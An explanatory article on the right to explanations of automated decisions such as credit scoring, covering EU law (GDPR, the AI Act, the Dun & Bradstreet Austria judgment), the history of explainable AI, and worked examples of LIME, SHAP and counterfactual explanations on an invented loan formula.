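# Explanations of Automated Decisions: User Rights and Corporate Disclosure

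## What is an explanation of an automated decision, and when is it a right?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that someone makes based on software's output. Banks use them to grant credit, employers to screen job applications, and public agencies to set benefits. An explanation describes how or why the system produced its output for that person. In some countries, the law gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Otherwise, they depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

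Take an invented loan application. A bank gives every applicant a score:

score = 50 + income − (10 × missed payments) − (0.5 × debt ratio)

Income is measured in thousands of euros a year and the debt ratio in per cent. Anyone who scores 60 or more gets the loan. The applicant earns 30,000 euros a year and has two missed payments on record and a debt ratio of 20 per cent. Her score is 50 + 30 − 20 − 10 = 50, so the bank refuses her the loan.

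Income, missed payments and debt ratio are the features, the input data the system uses. The formula is the model. The threshold is 60 points, which the bank could change without changing the formula. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) treat the choice of a threshold as an ethical decision. No prediction of repayment is certain, so any threshold risks lending to people who default and refusing people who would have paid. The paper also distinguishes a person's true features from the values the decision maker has on file. If one of the applicant's two missed payments is a clerical mistake, the bank's arithmetic is correct but she should still have received the loan, because with one missed payment she scores 60.

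The developer is the software firm that fitted the formula to records of past loans and sold it to the bank. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the formula to decide about people, and the applicant is the affected person. EU law calls the developer the "provider", and the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page also covers a company that has others build a system and markets it under its own name. In the dispute behind the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by a separate company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She had to seek the reasons from that company rather than from the operator.

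### The system in general and the decision in particular

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the question "why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not credit-worthy?" A model can predict default well from features that correlate with it but do not cause it. The bank can tell an applicant that two missed payments lowered her score by 20 points, but nobody knows whether she would have repaid.

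The question about the system can be answered at two levels. A decision-level explanation is an account of why a particular person got a particular result. System-level disclosure is information about how the system works in general, addressed to no particular person. FICO, whose credit scores are standard among US lenders, publishes rough weights: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for the length of the credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. A borrower can learn from these weights which factors matter most, but not how many points she lost or whether the payment history on file is hers. Computer scientists make much the same distinction between "global" and "local" explanations. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes it as the difference between explaining a mechanism and explaining an instance.

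Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, observe that before a decision a company can explain only the system, since there is no individual result yet. In their credit score example, the company can tell people beforehand which types of data count, what the score is for and how it may affect their interest rate. Afterwards, it can also tell a person their own score, the data used to calculate it and the weight of each item.

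They allow an exception for simple models that a company discloses in full, and the invented bank could qualify. If the bank printed its formula on the application form, the applicant could work out her 50 points before applying and see exactly what would keep her from being approved.

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, has moved some distance in that direction. Its new score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria; according to PwC Legal, the old method drew on about 250 data points. PwC Legal also reports that a consumer with no payment disruptions receives 264 points for that criterion. SCHUFA calls the result the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks, but vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, describes complaints from people whose rating fell from very good to "good", "acceptable" or lower, although nothing in their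 finances had changed. One of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Although these complaints can't establish how common the experience is, they show that a person can want to know both how the score came about and why anybody should accept it, and a table of points helps mainly with the first.

### What the explanation is for

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes explanations by purpose. In the loan case, the explanation is a different sentence for each purpose.

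Justification concerns whether the bank should be using the system at all. The bank might write: "Among our past borrowers, those who scored 60 or more repaid far more often than those who scored less." This is evidence about a track record. Lay people cannot be expected to test it, so Huang and Grote place the burden on developers and deployers, with experts to produce and check the figures. The sentence could be perfectly true and the bank could still have misjudged this applicant. (Not everyone accepts so clean a separation. Huang and Grote cite an opposing view, on which justifying a decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision.)

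Recourse means steps a person can take to get a better decision next time. A bank might tell a loan applicant, "If your income rises to 40,000 euros and nothing else changes, you will score 60 and we will approve the loan." Advice like this assumes that the refusal was sound and that the bank and the applicant both want her to qualify.

Contestation is challenging a past decision as wrong in order to have it revoked or changed. A useful explanation for this purpose might read, "Our records show two missed payments, and each of them took 10 points off your score." An applicant who missed only one payment could then point out the error. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a person seeking recourse presumes that the decision is valid, while a person contesting it presumes that it may be mistaken. Huang and Grote add that the relationship between the person and the institution becomes adversarial.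 The institution may prefer that nobody finds the error, because it could lose trust or money if someone did.

These sentences are poor substitutes for one another. The advice about income remains true even if the second missed payment was recorded by mistake, and an applicant who follows it will spend years earning an extra 10,000 euros to make up for the error. Huang and Grote give a similar example of a mortgage applicant whom the bank refuses because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the result, exposes the error only if it mentions that ratio. Showing her the data on file would be simpler and would reveal every such mistake.

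Companies also explain decisions for their own purposes. Martens and colleagues list five reasons for explaining AI systems, one of which is to increase acceptance and adoption. An explanation written for that reason may be accurate, but the company didn't choose it to help the applicant check her refusal.

### When the applicant can insist

The bank could send the applicant any of these sentences because she has a legal right to it or because the bank chose to. The two cases differ in five ways.

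| | Right to an explanation | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand it? | The affected person | Nobody |
| Who sets its content? | Legislators, courts and authorities | The company |
| Does it concern the individual case? | Yes, where the right covers the decision itself | Often no, though some companies add personal details |
| Who can check it? | An authority or court, which can require the underlying information | Outsiders, as far as the company lets them |
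| What follows if it is false or missing? | The person can complain, go to court and seek an order | If missing, usually nothing; if false, it depends on other law, such as rules on misleading statements |

Two EU laws could help the applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. People request the information about a decision from the "controller", the organisation responsible for processing their data.

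The AI Act contains a separate right, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. An affected person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a human makes the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and she must consider that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

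The current legal effect of Article 86 is uncertain. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) records that amendments in July 2026 postponed the requirements for the relevant high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III. Article 86 is in chapter IX, but the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in chapter III, section 1. A deployer could therefore argue that the right applies to no system until December 2027, because none counts as high-risk before then.

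The GDPR shows how an explanation can go from voluntary to obligatory while the wording of the access right stays the same. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation entitled people to information about how a system functions, but not about the decision in their own case. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) found the official guidelines of the time consistent with that reading, because they treated explaining a past decision as voluntary for companies. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reading in February 2025. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data in a form that the person can understand.

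The case also illustrates how the last two rows of the table work in practice. Dun & Bradstreet had given the woman a score and told her that certain data about her had "equal weighting". According to that explanation, her credit standing was very good, yet the phone operator had turned her down as unable to pay 10 euros a month. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain. The company sued, pleading a trade secret, and in October 2019 a court found that it had broken the law. The company supplied nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act, saying the company had already done enough. She challenged that refusal in court, and more than five years after the 2019 decision the EU's highest court was still settling what she was entitled to. It held that if the real assessment differed from the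 one she had received, the company must explain the difference, and that it must give any information it regards as secret to the authority or court, which weighs the interests. Her legal right did not get her a quick answer, but it let her bring the mismatch between the explanation and the phone operator's refusal before a court, which she could not have done with a description on a company website. A guide for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or sue over the decision itself.

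### Disclosure that the law compels in general

Some companies voluntarily disclose information about individuals, while some disclosures required by law are general. For example, consumers can see the same SCHUFA score that businesses see, and FICO delivers a short set of "score factors" with a consumer's score. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require notice of automated decision-making when an organisation collects a person's data or obtains it from elsewhere, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies these duties as concerning a system's general logic.

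The AI Act further separates the duty to disclose from the person affected by the decision. It defines "instructions for use" as information the developer provides to the deployer. In the loan case, the software firm would give them to the bank, and the applicant would have no claim to them. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that other transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. These apply to products that talk to users, generate content or score emotions or biometrics, whether or not the system counts as high-risk.

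Suppose the invented bank takes applications through a chatbot that doesn't disclose that it is a machine. The applicant could complain to a market surveillance authority, which the law firm Steptoe says anyone can do if they have grounds to think someone has breached the Act. The authority might then require that disclosure, but she would still have to use a different provision to ask the bank why she scored 50.

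## How did explainable AI become a field of research?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for explaining the outputs of AI systems. Martens and colleagues trace the name to a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. Programmers were already writing explanation functions into medical software in the 1970s, for doctors and for other programmers. Later researchers designed explanations for intelligence analysts and machine-learning engineers, and seldom for the people the decisions were about.

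### Expert systems and their rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and which drugs to prescribe. It was an expert system, meaning that it applied rules supplied by human specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could question it. During a consultation, MYCIN asked for facts about the patient, such as whether the infection began in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply, the conditions it had already established and the conclusion that the answer might support. Typing WHY again showed why the program needed that conclusion, and typing HOW showed the evidence for a condition. In one sample session, the user asks how the program established the result of a staining test, and it replies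 "You said so" and gives the number of the question the user had answered.

MYCIN could explain its advice because it kept a record of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried. Its rules were built from about 60 standard components, which the program could translate into English. Doctors could therefore see the steps that had actually produced the advice, and a doctor who had mistyped a test result could trace a wrong conclusion back to the mistake.

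MYCIN's explanation function began as a debugging aid. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the system's developers recall that Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then saw that an English version would help doctors. Looking back, the developers gave five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. None of these concerned explaining the advice to patients. Doctors were morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice, so they needed grounds for accepting it. In the team's survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for such a system.

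MYCIN could list its rules but not explain why they were medically sound. Clancey ran into this limit while building a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule rejected the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but nobody had put that reason into the program. MYCIN also could not give a medical reason for the order of its questions, because it often depended on the order in which the developers had entered the rules.

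Gunning and Aha recount in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that expert systems also proved too brittle for real-world problems. The methods that succeeded them learn a model from data. A neural network, for example, computes its output using a very large number of numerical weights that are adjusted during training. An engineer can print out every weight and every multiplication, but none of them corresponds to a reason that somebody wrote down, so the record of steps no longer explains much.

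### DARPA's programme and the EU's new law

DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and began the research in May 2017. It aimed to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Eleven teams developed explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Some teams altered neural networks to make them learn more explainable features, and some built models that people can read directly. Others experimented on a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. This last approach is a form of post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the model's output after the model has produced it.

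DARPA had in mind an end user with a task to perform. Gunning and Aha cite an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route. Both need to know when to rely on the system, and both can disregard it. An applicant who is refused a loan can't disregard the decision, and needs to know whether it was right.

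About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a summary by the programme's manager, Turek, reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more useful when the system was wrong. This is promising for anyone who wants to contest a decision, although the programme tested explanations for a system's users, not for people trying to overturn its results.

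Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) concluded in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that there was no universal solution because different users need different explanations. They also qualified the programme's initial assumption that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain. In some cases, work on explanation improved accuracy. Turek gives the example of an image classifier whose accuracy on pictures of aircraft rose from 87.5% to 88.9% when it used algorithms first developed for explanation.

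The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, four months before DARPA's call. Under this law, the person asking for an explanation could be the subject of the decision. Researchers responded quickly. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, explicitly with the regulation in mind.

Legal compliance has nevertheless remained a minor motive for using explanation methods. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites EU law as a reason for the growing attention to explainability, but only one of the 15 specialists interviewed gave compliance as a motive. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 users of post-hoc methods, of whom 8.8% named compliance as a goal. About 71% of respondents worked at universities, so a survey of banks or insurers might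 well give a higher figure.

Rules do not guarantee good explanations either. In the experiments behind *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), 194 participants in a graduate course designed explanations for a device that diagnoses diabetic eye disease. Most designed explanations that nurses and patients could not have understood. Enforcing a policy on explanations made participants comply with it somewhat better but did little to improve the quality of their explanations. The participants had no special training in explaining AI to lay people, which is probably also true of many working developers.

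### Criticism from inside the field

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argued that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term and wanted interpretability for different reasons. Some meant that a person could follow the model's workings, while others meant that a separate method could produce a plausible account of its output. The terminology is still vague. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. New methods were the main contribution of 77% of the papers, but only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve. Seven of the 15 specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable. As long as the terms have no agreed meaning, a company can call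 almost any product explainable.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller argued that computer scientists were relying on their own intuitions about good explanations and ignoring decades of work on the subject by philosophers and psychologists. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect a few selected causes. A borrower who is refused a loan and given the weights of sixty features has more information than she can use, and may still not know why she was refused when others were approved. Martens and colleagues repeat a sharper version of the criticism, that explainable AI resembles "inmates running the asylum" because researchers' interests drive it.

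Few explainable AI researchers test their explanations on people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers by keyword and found human studies in 128, or 0.7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues found them in 11% of a much smaller set. The gap probably comes from how each team searched. Suh's team checked only the 253 papers that contained certain terms, so it may have missed some human studies. Even at 11%, about nine papers in ten offer no evidence that anyone understood the explanation.

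In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called for high-stakes decisions to use models that people can read directly instead of opaque models explained afterwards. She argued that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model. If it matched the model in every case, the model would be unnecessary, and wherever the two differ, the explanation is wrong. She also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate, especially on orderly data such as credit records. The invented bank's scoring formula is the kind of model she recommends, because the sum that produces the applicant's 50 points is also the explanation.

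Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where feasible. Nine further respondents to their survey used only such models, and seven of them said this had helped significantly with their goals, compared with 44.1% of the users of post-hoc methods. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, and they may have had easier problems. The researchers also concede that Rudin's proposal is limited because nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of many modern systems, including large language models.

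### Who received the explanations?

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, a study of how organisations used explanations, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other thirty or so described how their organisations had used them. The explanations went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release.

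The study lists eight examples of deployed explanations. Five were for engineers, including counterfactual explanations for a model concerning access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, who use a model's output to make decisions about others. A loan officer might therefore see why the model scored an applicant badly while the applicant saw nothing. The common term "end user" does not distinguish between them, because it can mean either the loan officer or the applicant.

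Some of the reasons were technical. Certain explanations took too long to compute, and others risked exposing private data. Many also reflected accidental correlations and conflicted with what experts in the subject believed. Engineers could learn from these conflicts, but organisations hesitated to show them to outsiders. Many organisations had also never decided what explanations were for. One research scientist said that management had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, and some organisations came to treat it as a formality. There was some demand from outside. One company that was not yet using the tools wanted them for answering customer complaints. Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so companies in general may have been even less forthcoming.

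No study has repeated these interviews across industries, but two studies from 2026 give a partial update. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked their 34 respondents whom the explanations in a recent project were for, allowing several answers. Machine-learning specialists were named by 61.8%, experts in other subjects by 50% and non-experts by 29.4%. So lay people are now an intended audience in a substantial minority of projects. It is less clear whether the explanations reached them, since 44.1% of respondents reported difficulty explaining results to end users.

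Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, partly based their questions on those of Bhatt's team. They interviewed 15 people at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel, about the software that recommends articles. No organisation said it used explainability algorithms, though three had internal dashboards that helped engineers discuss recommendations with editors. One interviewee summed up the newsroom's fear of complaints as "don't poke the bear". Another recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the system in its first year. These newsrooms had much less reason to explain their recommendations than lenders have to explain their decisions, because a poor article recommendation does little harm.

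*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) offers a commercial reason for the pattern. Companies have an incentive to give decision makers, such as physicians, explanations they can act on, but no such incentive to help patients, who might use the information against the organisation that made the decision.

### The turn to language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made older explanation methods harder to apply. Specialists in language systems commonly change or remove words in a text and observe how the output changes. Interviewees told Dhaini and colleagues between December 2023 and September 2024 that the usual methods were infeasible for the largest models. Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used did not meet their goals.

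Many researchers have turned to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. One widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the network's internal activity down into components that researchers try to match with recognisable concepts. Among the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified, mechanistic interpretability grew from 20% of explainability papers at the ICLR conference in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Across all the conferences, papers on it slightly outnumbered those on feature attribution, the older family of methods that give each feature a share of the result.

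In practice, 70.6% of the 34 survey respondents had used feature attribution, and 11.8% had used mechanistic interpretability. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave them lower priority. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on model internals from their criticism if its main purpose is scientific understanding, since the researchers don't claim that it serves anybody outside the laboratory.

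Language systems already help make decisions about people. Dhaini and colleagues spoke to an engineer who worked on matching résumés to jobs, where explainability was a main requirement. They also spoke to a data scientist who found explanations helpful for understanding why a model accepted or rejected claims. Research on models' internals could benefit job applicants indirectly, for example if a developer discovered that a model penalised career breaks and corrected it. To tell a rejected applicant what counted against her, someone would have to run the analysis on her own application and explain the result in words she could follow. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that the field as a whole still struggles to make explanations understandable, especially to children, people with less education and people with little digital experience.

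## How do the main explanation methods work?

The invented bank's formula is so simple that the applicant needs no special method to see why she scored 50. This makes it a good test case, because anyone can compare a method's output with the correct answer. Lenders need the methods for models that combine hundreds of decision trees, whose scores nobody can work out by hand.

Three of the most common methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, are post-hoc. In their general form they need only the model's inputs and outputs, so a company can use them on almost any model without disclosing how it works. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) describe two kinds of resulting statement. LIME and SHAP, which are feature attribution methods, lead to statements such as "her missed payments counted against her".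 Counterfactual explanations lead to statements such as "with one missed payment fewer, she would have received the loan".

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate for records similar to one person's.

The software first creates variations of the applicant's record. One might have an income of 33,000 euros, another a single missed payment, and a third an income of 45,000 euros, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 40 per cent. It runs each through the bank's model, which returns 53, 60 and 75 points. It then gives each variation a weight according to its closeness to her real record, so the third counts for little. Finally, it looks for the simple formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

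Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is a variation of the applicant's record, f(z) is its score from the bank's model and g(z) is its score from the simple formula. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the applicant's record and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) penalises complexity, usually by limiting the number of features in the explanation.

The bank's model is a weighted sum of three features. If the penalty allows all three, LIME recovers their weights: plus 1 point for each 1,000 euros of income, minus 10 for each missed payment and minus 0.5 for each percentage point of debt ratio. The applicant learns how small changes affect her score, but not where the threshold lies or whether her record is correct.

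LIME is less reliable when the model bends sharply near the person's record. Suppose the bank deducted nothing for one missed payment and 20 points for two or more. The applicant, with two missed payments, would still score 50. LIME might compare her with otherwise identical people who have one or three. The best straight line through the results falls by 10 points per missed payment, but removing one of hers would add 20 points, and adding a third would change nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest measuring how well the simple formula fits the sampled variations and showing the user the result. This would estimate the explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the output.

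LIME's explanations also depend on which variations the software happens to draw. The method's inventors considered it fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook.

LIME has been useful to developers. For text, it creates variations by deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the program was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. They could not have learned this from the accuracy figure alone.

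### SHAP

SHAP gives each feature a share of the difference between a person's score and the average score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the features are the players and the score is the payout.

Suppose the bank's average applicant earns 35,000 euros and has 0.5 missed payments and a debt ratio of 30 per cent. The average score is 50 + 35 − 5 − 15 = 65. Someone who knew nothing about the applicant would expect her to score 65. On learning that she earns 30,000 euros, they would lower the estimate to 60. Her two missed payments would lower it to 45, and her debt ratio of 20 per cent would raise it to 50. Each feature's contribution is the change it makes to the estimate.

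In many models, the size of a step depends on the order in which the features come. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. For feature j, the formula is:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S ranges over every set of features that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that score when j is also known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j.

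For a weighted sum of unrelated features, the order makes no difference. As Aas, Jullum and Løland show in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), the formula then reduces to weight × (value − average):

- Income: 1 × (30 − 35) = −5
- Missed payments: −10 × (2 − 0.5) = −15
- Debt ratio: −0.5 × (20 − 30) = +5

The three contributions add up to −15, which is the difference between 65 and the applicant's 50. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive contributions that meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must contribute zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before. The original LIME does not guarantee all three.

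The calculation quickly becomes too long to do in full as the number of features grows. Three features form eight sets, but sixty form more than a billion billion. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, therefore estimates the values from a sample of the sets.

An applicant could easily misread a SHAP value. The bank's formula takes 10 points off for her debt ratio, yet SHAP gives that feature +5, because she has less debt than average and the average applicant loses 15 points. Aas and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP explain different things. SHAP explains how far her score is from the average over everyone, while LIME explains how far it is from an average over similar people. The choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the use of revolving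 credit becomes the largest factor when the applicant is compared with approved applicants whose payment histories are more alike.

SHAP also leaves out the threshold. It divides up the 15-point gap between the applicant's score and the average, but she needed only 10 more points to get the loan.

### When the features are related

To calculate v(S), the software must fill in values for the features not in S. Lundberg and Lee's practical method assumes that features are independent, meaning that one gives no information about another. In the loan case, it fills in the average debt ratio of 30 per cent even after accounting for the two missed payments, although people who miss payments often have more debt than others.

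Suppose the bank's applicants with two missed payments have an average debt ratio of 50 per cent, and those with a debt ratio of 20 per cent have 0.3 missed payments on average. Income is unrelated to either. Putting these figures into the Shapley formula changes the contribution of missed payments from −15 to −21 and that of the debt ratio from +5 to +11, even though the bank's formula, the applicant's record and her score stay the same.

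Aas and colleagues regard the adjusted figures as the true Shapley values, and warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. But if the bank removed the debt ratio from its formula, the adjusted method would still give the ratio a contribution of +1, because a low debt ratio is a sign of fewer missed payments. The unadjusted figures would better serve an applicant who wants to know what the bank's formula did with her data. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that attempts to fix such problems create further complications, including the need to reason about causes.

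In *Explainability in machine learning*, Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino (2026) tested how much related features matter in practice. They created artificial datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which a weighted sum of the features plus random noise determined the outcome. The features were independent in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other, with a typical correlation of about 0.2, which the researchers consider realistic for credit data. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset and used SHAP, LIME and two other methods to rank the features by importance. They repeated the experiment 500 times.

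With independent features, the rankings almost matched the true order. With correlated features, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

These figures probably overstate the explanation methods' errors. The researchers compared the rankings with the process that generated the data, not with what the trained models had learned. A model trained on correlated features may rely on the wrong one, and an explanation that correctly reported this would have counted as an error. The experiment also ranked features for a whole dataset and did not test explanations of individual decisions. The results are still a strong reason not to treat such a ranking as a list of the true causes of default.

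Both Aas's team and the Bank of England researchers suggest reporting related features as a group. This works well in the loan case, where missed payments and debt ratio together contribute −10 points with or without the adjustment. The applicant would get a more stable figure but would no longer see the two features separately, so a mistake in the number of missed payments would be harder to spot.

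### Counterfactual explanations

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for the smallest change to the record that would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* expresses the search as an optimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real record, x′ is the changed one, f(x′) is its score and y′ is the score she needs, 60. The first term is large when the changed record's score is far from 60, and the second is large when the changed record is far from the real one. The software solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the score is close enough to 60.

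Three single changes would bring the applicant to exactly 60 points:

- One missed payment instead of two: 50 + 30 − 10 − 10 = 60
- An income of 40,000 euros instead of 30,000: 50 + 40 − 20 − 10 = 60
- No debt: 50 + 30 − 20 − 0 = 60

Which of them she hears about depends on the distance d. Someone has to decide how many euros are as large a change as one missed payment. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the middle value:

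d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

This measure favours changing a few features a lot over changing many features a little, which keeps the explanation short. But it fails for some features. If applicants have 0.5 missed payments on average, at least half of them have none. The typical deviation is then normally zero, so the formula divides by zero.

The developer would have to choose another scale. Suppose one missed payment, 8,000 euros of income and 10 percentage points of debt ratio each count as one unit. The three changes then have distances of 1, 1.25 and 2, so the explanation is about the applicant's missed payments, which have the smallest distance. If 20,000 euros of income counted as one unit, the distance for income would be 0.5, and the explanation would be about her income instead. Both explanations would be true, which is why the inventors of the method recommend giving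 people several different counterfactuals.

The choice of distance measure for finding counterfactuals was tested on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. A plain squared distance produced absurd advice, including a grade average of −1.6. A weighted distance gave usable explanations without requiring anyone to explain the network's 941 weights. For example, one student would have had an average predicted grade with an exam score of 34. For both black students, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals did not change race, but this does not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions.

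Counterfactuals also have a problem with related features, because the method changes one feature and holds the others constant. If the applicant's debt ratio is her debt of 6,000 euros divided by her income, earning more would also lower the ratio, and she would reach 60 points at an income of about 37,900 euros. The advice to earn 10,000 euros more a year would then overstate the increase she needs by about 2,100 euros.

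Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell defend the simplification. They argue that one purpose of a counterfactual is to help people find mistakes in their data, and that a clerical error in one entry doesn't usually change the others. They also doubt that companies could build accurate causal models and explain them to lay people. Their defence is reasonable for checking a past decision, although, as Huang and Grote argue, counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find data errors. It is weaker for advice about the future, because a change in one part of a person's life usually affects others.

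### Models that need no second method

The bank's formula is an interpretable model. The table below sets it out as points, beside the results of the other methods:

| Feature | On file | Points under the formula | SHAP contribution | Single change that reaches 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | 50 | 65 | – |
| Income | 30,000 euros | +30 | −5 | 10,000 euros more |
| Missed payments | 2 | −20 | −15 | One fewer |
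| Debt ratio | 20% | −10 | +5 | No debt |
| Total | – | 50 | 50 | – |

The applicant can use the second and third columns and the threshold to work out everything else in the table except the SHAP contributions, which also require the averages. She can check the values on file, calculate the effect of any change or combination of changes, and confirm that the bank added up her points correctly.

A points table shows that a missed payment subtracts 10 points, but not why. In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) describe software that builds such tables automatically, and caution that the points are not causal effects. When features are correlated, training may give one feature points that reflect another, so the table may suggest the wrong reason for a score even though its arithmetic is exact.

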